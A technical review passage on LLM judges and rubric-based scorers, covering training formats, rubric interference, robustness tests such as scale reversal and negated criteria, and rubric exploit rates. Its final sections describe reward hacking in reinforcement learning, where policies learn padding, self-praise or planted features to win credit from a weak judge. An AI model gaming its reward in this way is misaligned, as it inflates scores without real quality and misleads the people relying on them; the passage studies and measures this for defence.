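### Training in several formats

Developers now commonly train one judge in several formats. R3, for example, uses pointwise, pairwise and binary examples. Such a judge is tested only in formats it was trained on, so good results do not show that skill in one format transfers to another.

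*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) tested this transfer directly. They fine-tuned a separate Qwen3-8B judge for each of six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response contains a hallucination, and always tested it on single responses. Each judge was trained on only one criterion, so the experiment tests a change of format but not of rubric.

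| Training | Macro F1 on yes-or-no questions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions only | 87.9 |
| One judge for each format, weights averaged | 86.6 |
| Both formats together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs did not break the judge, as a change of format had broken Prometheus, but it gained only 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 from yes-or-no training. This is probably because a judge can choose between two responses by seeing which comes closer to meeting the criterion, whereas to answer yes or no it has to know how close a response must come to count as meeting it.

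Adding pairs to yes-or-no training did help. For each training response, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a counterpart intended to get the opposite verdict while changing as little else as possible, and DeepSeek-R1 checked the pair in both orders. The judge could then learn what separates a yes from a no. The pairs also added new responses, so the format may not explain the whole gain of 2.5 points.

*Prometheus 2* had reported the opposite ranking, with averaged weights doing better than joint training. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference with a simple approximation. Consider one weight of the model. Let $\theta_1$ be its best value for yes-or-no questions and $\theta_2$ its best value for pairs, and let $a$ and $b$ be the curvatures of the two losses, which measure how quickly each loss grows as the weight moves away from its best value. If a share $w$ of the training data is yes-or-no questions,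 joint training leads to

$$\theta=\frac{wa\,\theta_1+(1-w)b\,\theta_2}{wa+(1-w)b}.$$

Suppose $\theta_1=0$, $\theta_2=1$ and the two formats have equal shares of data. If this weight matters ten times as much for yes-or-no questions as for pairs ($a=1$, $b=0.1$), joint training sets it to 0.09, close to the best value for yes-or-no questions. Averaging the two finished judges sets it to 0.5 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. However, averaging also cancels random errors when the two judges learned from unrelated data, as in *Prometheus 2*. Here both formats used the same material, so there was less to cancel, and the averaged judge did worse than the judge trained only on yes-or-no questions on four of the six criteria.

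A reward model's training labels do not have to be in the same format as its answers. *J1* (2025) describes a judge that scores single responses from 0 to 10 but learns from pairs by reinforcement learning. It scores the two responses separately and is rewarded if the better one gets the higher score. This avoids position bias, because the judge never sees the responses side by side. However, the reward would be the same for scores of 2 and 3 as for 8 and 9, so it does not determine what an 8 means. A developer who needs a pass mark would still need some responses with known scores. *Pair2Score* (2026) uses both kinds of label, training an essay scorer first on pairs and then on absolute scores.

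Experiments with reinforcement learning have not settled which answer format to use either. *MENLO* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning for training judges of how natural a response sounds in 47 languages. The fine-tuned judges predict grades directly, while those trained by reinforcement learning reason first, so a difference between them could come from either the reasoning or the training method.

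### When one criterion affects another

Most rubrics have several criteria, and giving a judge the whole list at once saves money. The judge should still reach the same verdict on each criterion as it would if it saw that criterion alone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines "rubric interference" as any departure from this. The study tested general-purpose Qwen and Llama models for interference by comparing separate verdicts with joint ones, enlarging the list, reordering it, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

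Interference was common. When Qwen3-32B graded medical answers from HealthBench, 88.7% of its verdicts were the same in both modes, but only 36% of the answers kept all their verdicts. If each verdict had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, about 30% of answers with ten criteria would keep all their verdicts (0.887¹⁰), so the 36% reflects occasional changes spread over many criteria. These changes were not random noise, because repeating the same request gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

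Scores were less consistent when the prompt listed more criteria. On ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the prompt and 0.36 with eight. Larger models were more consistent on HealthBench but not on ResearchQA.

In one case, a model had to fill in a missing term and answered "business ethics management" without a usable source. When Qwen3-14B judged the criteria separately, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. It gave 4, 2 and 4 when it judged them together. The total was still 10, so a developer who looked only at totals would have missed both changes. Such changes don't always cancel out, though. On FLASK, which has three criteria per answer, Qwen3-32B's totals from separate and joint judging correlated at only 0.79.

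The study's remedy, called SARA, trains the judge to reproduce its own separate judgments:

1. The judge grades a response under the whole list, with a short analysis for each criterion.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt, and gives its probability for every next token.
3. Training moves the judge's own probabilities, which it computed with the full list in view, towards the copy's.
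4. A second term in the loss keeps the verdicts and layout close to what the copy would write with the full list.

Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones. No human or stronger model supplies scores. The table shows how often separate and joint verdicts matched before and after this training.

| Judge and data | Same verdict (%), before | After | All verdicts the same (%), before | After |
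|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 81.9 | 87.4 | 22 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ResearchQA | 77.4 | 91.4 | 22 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B, FLASK | 72.0 | 81.0 | 41 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B, HealthBench | 88.7 | 88.1 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B, ResearchQA | 72.0 | 88.0 | 25 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B, FLASK | 70.1 | 83.6 | 41 | 59 |

The new skill transferred between datasets. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained on ResearchQA improved on FLASK from 72.2% to 82.0%, slightly more than the same model did after training on FLASK. Ordinary fine-tuning on the separate verdicts made the judge just as consistent on ResearchQA but changed its original judgments more. SARA also made the judges write more, about 50% more for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, which reduces the savings from joint grading.

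However, consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate, and the separate verdicts were not always better. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it judged the criteria together and 72.9% when it judged them separately. After SARA, agreement for its joint verdicts fell to 73.1%. The study's claim that SARA preserved or improved agreement with GPT-4.1 is roughly true of the other three models, but not of Qwen3-8B. Reading related criteria together may sometimes help a weak judge understand what each one means.

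### One criterion at a time or the whole list

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, measured accuracy instead of consistency. Their benchmark has 3,486 yes-or-no judgments about whether a response follows one requirement of an instruction. They tested prompted judges on a sample of these, giving them either one criterion or the whole list, with and without reasoning. The figures are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

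| What the judge receives and writes | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole list, reasoning first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion, reasoning first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Reasoning added 7 to 9 points, and separating the criteria added 7 to 12. Using both also brought different judges' scores closer together. When three prompted judges graded the same responses from a small Qwen model, their scores ranged from 55% to 80% with the whole list of criteria at once and no reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with separate criteria and reasoning.

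Grading criteria separately probably helps less on ordinary data than on Pan and colleagues' benchmark, because of how they chose its cases. Four judges first graded whole lists of criteria, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then graded the remaining criteria one at a time, and where they now agreed, their verdict became the correct answer. The benchmark therefore over-represents cases where whole-list grading is unreliable, and many of its correct answers come from separate grading. It kept about 17% of the original 20,685 criteria. People agreed with 85% of the 160 labels they checked.

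The answer format cannot make up for a judge's lack of ability. GPT-4o reached only 56.0% on the harder cases, even when it judged one criterion at a time and reasoned before answering.

These were all prompted judges. A rubric-trained scorer that learns from whole lists faces a further risk, because it writes its verdicts in order and each can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose half of the training responses meet each of two criteria, and 85% get the same verdict on both. The scorer can copy its first verdict and be right 85% of the time without checking the second criterion. This shortcut fails on the responses for which separate criteria are useful, such as a correct answer with no explanation. Shuffling the criteria would not remove the shortcut, since the verdicts would still tend to match. Adding unrelated criteria, or selecting more training responses on which the verdicts differ,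 would make copying less reliable. A developer can check for copying by grading a few hundred responses with the whole list and with one criterion at a time, then looking at those that meet one criterion but not the other.

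## Testing whether the scorer follows the rubric it is given

A developer can test whether a scorer follows its rubric by changing the rubric while keeping the responses fixed. Some changes should leave every score unchanged, and others should move the scores by an amount the developer can work out beforehand. High agreement with human scores does not prove that the scorer follows the rubric, because a scorer can often match those scores by judging general quality.

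### Two kinds of change

The test has three steps:

1. Score every response twice under the original rubric. Any differences between the two runs are random noise.
2. Change only the surface form of the rubric. For example, reword the criteria, list them in a different order, or replace the numbers with letters. The new scores should match the first run about as often as the second run did.
3. Change the meaning by removing a criterion, swapping it for another or negating it. The scores should now move by the right amount.

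Someone has to check that the changes in step 2 keep the rubric's meaning. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding representative examples and context to a rubric increased agreement between human and automatic graders. A rewording that adds an example may therefore change the standard.

For step 3, the verdict on each criterion determines the correct scores. The reply about sodium bicarbonate earned 11 of 16 points, or 0.69, because it met every criterion except the one on the dose. The table shows how its score should change and the scores that two invented scorers gave it.

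| Change to the rubric | Correct score | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reword every criterion | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| List the criteria in reverse order | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Remove the criterion on the dose | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Remove the criterion on the formula | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Negate the criterion on the dose | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Negate the criterion on the formula | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

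Scorer A's scores don't depend on the rubric, which may barely hurt its performance in training if the same responses do well under every rubric. It therefore passes the rewording and reordering tests perfectly. A developer who tested only for stability would wrongly choose it over Scorer B, which does slightly worse on those tests but responds to some changes in the rubric's meaning.

To summarise the second half of the test, let $e_i$ be the correct change in a score and $d_i$ the scorer's actual change. Then

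$$b=\frac{\sum_i e_i d_i}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

is 1 for a scorer that follows every change and 0 for one that ignores them all. For scorer B, the last four rows give $b=0.24$, so its scores moved about a quarter as far as they should have. A real test would use many responses, so that random noise in $d_i$ averages out.

A response that meets every criterion cannot show whether the scorer takes account of a criterion's removal, because the correct score stays at 1. The test should also include both rubric changes that should raise scores and changes that should lower them. Otherwise, a scorer that gives higher scores after any edit could appear to follow the rubric.

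### Reversing the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven prompted judges by reversing the numbers on the scale while keeping the criteria the same. For example, if 5 meant "excellent" in the original rubric, 1 means "excellent" in the reversed one. They converted each reversed score $s$ to $6-s$ to compare it with the original score.

Suppose a judge gives a summary 4 under the normal rubric. If it follows the score descriptions, it gives the same summary 2 under the reversed rubric, which converts back to 6 − 2 = 4. If it still treats higher scores as better and gives 4 again, the converted score is 6 − 4 = 2.

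Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, even at temperature 0, the setting that is meant to remove randomness. The team therefore ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

$$\Delta=A_{\text{floor}}-A_{\text{flip}},$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of identical scores in the two normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of identical scores in the first normal run and the converted reversed run. The table gives results for six of the judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries.

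| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Shortfall Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

(The published shortfalls were calculated from unrounded figures.) Gemma and GPT-5.4 show similar disagreement between the normal and reversed runs. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when the rubric stays the same, so reversal caused nearly all of its disagreement. GPT-5.4's scores vary even when the rubric stays the same, and this variation accounts for most of its disagreement.

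Across five benchmarks and seven judges, the shortfall exceeded 0.02 in 30 of 35 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. Kim and colleagues chose 0.02 as a guide to practical importance, not as a test of statistical significance. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the shortfall, which was larger for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 than for the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

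For GPT-4o-mini, difficulty in applying the reversed rubric consistently seems to explain little of the shortfall. The team ran each rubric twice on 1,413 SummEval ratings. The two normal runs agreed on 90.2% of ratings and the two reversed runs on 86.6%, but a normal and a reversed run agreed on only 65.0%. The shortfall is 25.2 points when measured against the agreement between normal runs, and 23.4 points when measured against the average of the two baselines.

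The effect also varied by criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest shortfall on consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. A judge may default to the usual meaning of the numbers when it has no text to check against. This explanation is incomplete, though, because safety had one of the largest shortfalls on another benchmark despite fairly explicit criteria.

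Unlike other surface changes, scale reversal can detect a scorer that gives a response the same number whatever the rubric says. On a 1–5 scale, scores are converted with $6-s$, which leaves only 3 unchanged. If 30% of such a scorer's scores are 3s, its converted scores will match its original scores only 30% of the time. But a scorer could adjust to 1 being the best score and still ignore the criteria, so scale reversal cannot replace tests that change what the criteria mean.

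#### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues also tried averaging the normal score and the converted reversed score. The average had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than one normal run in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040. On benchmarks with a correct answer for each pair, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, by up to 3.3 points.

Averaging any two runs can help by reducing noise and breaking ties, so a fair comparison needs two runs on each side. Across four judges and five benchmarks, the mixed average of one normal and one reversed run was not clearly better than both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. On RewardBench, for example, Gemma's mixed average beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2. For this judge, most of the benefit came from using the reversed scale rather than from mixing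 the two scales.

Averaging also cannot correct a judge that completely ignores the direction of the scale. Such a judge gives a response the same score $s$ on the original and reversed scales, so the average is $(s+6-s)/2=3$ for every response.

### Changing the order and the labels

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* made smaller changes. Its five prompted judges normally received the level descriptions in order from 1 to 5. The study reversed or randomised that order, or kept it and labelled the levels with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with a separate rubric for each task.

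| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 (%) | Random order (%) | Letter grades (%) | Roman numerals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 |

The scores that changed moved by 1.1 to 1.2 levels on average, but GPT-4o's correlation with human scores barely changed. It was 0.615 under the usual rubric and between 0.606 and 0.630 under the altered ones, so some alterations raised it slightly.

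These percentages overstate the effect of layout, because *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* has no repeated run under the original rubric to show how often scores change when the layout stays the same. Its judges ran at temperature 0, but scores can still vary at that setting. In the scale-reversal study, which also used temperature 0, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's SummEval ratings and about 22% of GPT-OSS-120B's changed between repeated runs.

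*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) separated a judge's preference for a position from its preference for a score. It treated the five levels as options in a multiple-choice question and showed the judge each response with the options in ten different orders. Each level appeared exactly twice in each position, so a judge that followed the descriptions would choose every position 20% of the time.

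On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even, at 20.3% and 21.1%. Because the direction of the bias depends on the judge, no single order of options suits them all. Using fewer levels does not necessarily help either, since both Gemma judges had a stronger position bias with two levels than with five.

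A separate experiment changed the order of the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores at once. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on where the criterion appeared in the list. On a five-point scale, the average score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points across judges and datasets, and the largest single gap was 0.80 points.

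These shifts can change which response scores highest. Xu and colleagues compared scores averaged over the ten orders of the levels with scores averaged over ten runs in the usual order. The two averages gave different top responses, out of four, on 15% to 41% of prompts. Although GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for a position, its top response still differed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Near-ties between responses probably explain part of this, but we can't tell how much without a comparison between two separate averages in the usual order.

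Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on its position preference. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list strengthened the preference by about a fifth, while adding a worked example at each end of the scale weakened it by about a third. Averaging scores over several orders was more reliable, improving correlation with human scores by up to 0.083 in 8 of 12 cases compared with the same number of runs in one order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about 70% of the gain from ten.

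A developer can also make the judge less sensitive to the rubric's layout by using a fixed checklist, as Hong and colleagues did in RULERS. RULERS was generally robust to rewording and reordering of the rubric.

### Changing what the rubric asks for

There is less research on whether scores change when they should. In the most direct test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B as a prompted judge of medical answers from HealthBench. They took 1,000 conversations, had another model reverse the meaning of a criterion, and checked the results by hand. The judge then assessed whether the same answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

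| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Answers by Gemma (%) | Answers by Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other unmet | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| Both met | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Both unmet | 82.4 | 64.7 |

The study assumes that reversing a criterion should always flip the verdict, but whether it should depends on how the reversal is worded. Suppose the original criterion is "recommends going to hospital". An answer that never mentions hospital fails it. The same answer would meet "does not recommend going to hospital" but fail "recommends against going to hospital". Marking both the original and the reversed criterion "unmet" is therefore wrong with the first wording and right with the second. The study does not report how many reversals were of each kind, so some of the 82.4% may be correct.

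For a clean test, the reversed criterion has to be true exactly when the original is false. A developer can check this by asking people to judge a small sample of responses against both versions. Each response should meet exactly one of them.

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a small Mistral model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of cases. It accepted 59.4% of the answers meant to pass and rejected 60.4% of those meant to fail. If its mistakes on the two answers were independent, it would get both right 35.9% of the time (0.594 × 0.604), close to the observed rate. This suggests that the judge is often wrong, or that the answers were badly made, rather than that the judge sticks to its first verdict.

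Another experiment trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria, without the answers. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%. The paper argues that a verdict should not be predictable from the rubric, but an accurate judge's verdicts would also be predictable if nearly every answer met some criteria and almost none met others. The classifier is still a useful baseline, because a scorer that barely beats it may be relying on how often each kind of criterion is met.

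*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent behaved safely under a written policy, using both cosmetic rewrites of the policy and real changes to its rules. Across the four main judges, the cosmetic rewrites affected the verdicts about as strongly as the real changes. Finding this required both kinds of change, because the judges would have seemed unstable if tested only with cosmetic rewrites and might have seemed to follow the policy if tested only with real changes.

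Replacing a whole rubric is a weaker test than changing one criterion, because most responses may get the same verdict under the old and new rubrics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had several judges grade university-level proofs under an expert rubric and then a course-specific one. The pattern of pass rates was similar, and the study concludes that the judges' own standards outweigh the rubric's instructions. But a judge that follows both rubrics perfectly will also have similar pass rates if most proofs deserve the same verdict under each. Proofs that should pass under one rubric and fail under the other would better show whether a judge follows the rubric it is given.

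### Testing the rubric as well as the scorer

A failed test may be the rubric's fault. If a criterion only asks for a "helpful" response, two reasonable paraphrases can lead even a careful grader to different scores. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, therefore treat a rubric as a measuring instrument. They keep the prompted judge the same, change the rubric, and measure four things:

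- **Structure:** whether each criterion measures one observable behaviour, with clear conditions for high and low scores.
- **Reliability:** whether different judges agree, whether the same judge picks the same winner again, and whether scores survive a paraphrase.
- **Preference fit:** whether the criteria apply to the prompts and help a judge predict people's choices.
- **Resistance to exploits:** how often a response gets a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion.

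For the last measure, one model generates 500 responses per criterion, written to score well without doing what the criterion is for. A second model scores them, and a third, which does not see the scores, judges whether each high-scoring response is a real exploit. The exploit rate is the share of all responses that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the third model confirms as exploits. People agreed with 72.7% of the exploits it confirmed, so the true rates may be lower.

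The table compares reusable rubrics from several methods. AgentEval generates criteria from a description of the task, and the others derive them from people's preferences between responses. Paraphrase stability is a rank correlation, where 1 means the order of the scores did not change. The last column covers one of the four datasets.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Winner changes on a repeat run (%) | Paraphrase stability | Exploit rate (%) | Criteria that apply to a typical prompt (%) |
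|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 28.1 | 0.702 | 33.0 | 82 |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 37.8 | 0.544 | 51.7 | 63 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 13.9 | 0.365 | 29.7 | 3 |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 26.3 | 0.597 | 46.4 | 58 |
| PReMISE, after repair | 0.519 | 27.4 | 0.609 | 36.0 | 58 |

No source was best on every measure. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed with one another fairly well, but over half of the exploits succeeded. Auto-Rubric had the fewest changed winners and successful exploits of these five, perhaps because its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts. AgentEval had the most stable scores under paraphrase, but its criteria applied slightly more often to prompts from other datasets than to those from its own. Criteria this general may be stable because a judge can apply them by rating overall quality, much as scorer A does.

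The repair step shows that a developer can sometimes fix the rubric instead of the scorer. Roy and colleagues gave a model examples of each criterion's failures and let it make a limited set of edits, such as stating when the criterion applies or what should not earn credit. They kept an edit only if it lowered the exploit rate without lowering agreement on development data. On average, the exploit rate fell by 10.4 points and agreement by 0.012.

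### The missing tests on fine-tuned scorers

All of these studies used prompted judges. No published study appears to have reversed the scale, reordered the levels or changed the labels for a scorer fine-tuned on rubric scores. The nearest evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues found that a more specific rubric barely changed the accuracy of *Prometheus* on factual tests, while Kumar and colleagues' essay scorer got worse without its level descriptions.

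Even a scorer fine-tuned on varied rubrics could fail the scale-reversal test. If 5 was the best score in every training example, as it was for *Prometheus*, the scorer could have learned to write "5" after praising a response without using the label. Scale reversal would then produce a large shortfall. If the scorer will only be given rubrics where 5 is best, this failure matters less than ignoring a negated criterion.

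The repeated run is especially important for these scorers. The published settings for *Prometheus* use a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model choose its words partly at random, so two runs can give different scores under the same rubric. A developer should test at the temperature the scorer will use.

A developer could vary the order and numbering of the training rubrics as well as their wording, as long as the scores still follow the descriptions. But *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* lists training for this kind of robustness as future work, so the benefit of such training is unproven.

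### How many responses to test

With 100 responses and a true agreement of 80%, the measured figure will typically fall anywhere from 72% to 88%, so a small test cannot distinguish 80% from 85%. For two separate sets of responses, the number needed in each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_1=0.80$ and $p_2=0.85$,

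$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.16+0.1275)}{0.0025}\approx 903.$$

Using the same responses for both measurements is cheaper. Suppose the second normal run matches the first on 85% of responses and the reworded run matches it on 80%. If only one of the two matches on 15% of responses, the calculation becomes

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.15-0.05^2)}{0.05^2}\approx 463.$$

Detecting a shortfall of 2 points, the threshold in the scale-reversal study, would take about 2,900 responses under the same assumption. Several responses to one prompt provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. With four responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the developer needs 1.6 times as many responses, or about 740 instead of 463.

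### An acceptance test for a new domain

The pass marks below are starting points, and a developer should tighten them where a wrong score would do serious harm. The mark for negated criteria allows for ordinary mistakes, because a scorer that is right 90% of the time on each version of a criterion, with independent errors, will get both right 81% of the time.

| Test | Pass mark | What a failure suggests |
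|---|---|---|
| Score the same responses twice under the same rubric | At least 95% identical scores | Chance decides too many scores. Lower the temperature or average several runs. |
| Reword, reorder or relabel the rubric | Agreement at most 5 points below that of the two identical runs | The scorer depends on the layout. Average over several layouts, or check whether the rubric is ambiguous. |
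| Reverse the scale | Same as above, after converting the scores | The scorer treats high numbers as good whatever the rubric says. |
| Negate one criterion | Both verdicts correct for at least 80% of responses | The scorer ignores the criterion, misses the negation or cannot judge that criterion at all. |
| Remove or swap a criterion | $b$ of at least 0.8 | The scorer relies on a general impression of quality. |
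| Compare with local human scores under the original rubric | Agreement close to that between two people | The scorer uses a different standard or lacks the ability to grade in this domain. |

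## Using the scorer as a reward in reinforcement learning

A scorer can pass all these tests and still fail as a reward. The tests use a fixed set of responses, whereas training keeps changing the policy's responses to raise their scores. If the scorer overrates some kind of response, the policy will produce more of it, even if it was too rare at first to affect the test results. This may be one reason preference accuracy can be a poor guide to policy quality, as it was for Rubric-ARM.

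### How training makes a rare error common

In this constructed example, a policy starts with three kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Share at the start | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Padded | 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The scorer is exactly right about 99% of the responses. The next table applies the earlier formula for ideal training, which weights a response with score $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

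| $\beta$ | Share of padded responses | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 0.025 | 85% | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Quality rises at first because the policy replaces ordinary responses with careful ones as well as padded ones. Once few ordinary responses are left, the policy can raise its score further only by replacing careful responses with padded ones.

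The padded response could have earned its 0.9 in two ways. The scorer may have credited criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet them all under a rubric with no criterion against padding. Let $R$ be the training reward, $R^*$ the reward that an accurate grader would give under the same rubric, and $Q$ the true quality. Then

$$R-Q=(R-R^*)+(R^*-Q).$$

The first bracket is scorer error, and the second is a gap in the rubric. A better scorer reduces only the first. A developer can estimate scorer error by having a stronger judge grade the same responses under the same rubric. Estimating the rubric gap requires a judge with different criteria or none.

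All the experiments below used prompted judges rather than rubric-trained scorers.

### When the judge credits what is missing

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model). Each judge supplied the reward for one run on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-generated collection. Every 25 steps, the reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses to 300 test prompts per subject.

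Their main measure covers what the policy has just learned. It is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training (%) | New credits that the panel rejects (%) | Growth in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
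| Weak judge, medical | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 | 4.1× |
| Weak judge, science | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 | 2.4× |
| Strong judge, medical | 92.1 | 15–21, no trend | 2.8× |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1 | 19–28, no trend | 1.6× |

The training reward from the weak judge kept rising while the reference score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical prompts, so using a larger policy did not prevent it.

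The share of rejected credits can rise even if exploitation isn't growing, because random changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the new credits once real improvements run out. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded under physicians' criteria. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of a quarter of its gain but still above its starting score. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed about there.

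Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. The examples below apply them to the bicarbonate question.

| Error | Share (%) | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | The reply mentions a partial correction but not the risk it avoids. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6 | The reply recommends a low dose, and the judge infers the reason for it. |
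| Checking too loosely | 29.4 | The reply says to give bicarbonate gradually, and the judge credits the dose of 150 mEq. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from basic limits of checking rubrics rather than faults of one model. The sorting method may also have made the judges look alike, because GPT-5.4 summarised each error in one sentence that left out the subject matter before a smaller model classified it. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind of error whatever its cause.

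### Planting an error on purpose

Natural errors are hard to study because several occur together and nobody knows exactly when a policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known preference to the reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b.$$

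$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5, the policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The four features were particular words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise and a fixed format.

The policy learned to exploit the preference in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which both the use of the feature and the gap between the two rewards became large. The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, compares the odds that a successful response has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

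| Training data | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct (instruction following) | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier for features that already tended to occur in good responses. A simple approximation explains why. If a share $p$ of responses has the feature, a small training step changes $p$ roughly in proportion to

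$$\mathrm{Cov}(b,J_{\text{clean}})+\alpha p(1-p).$$

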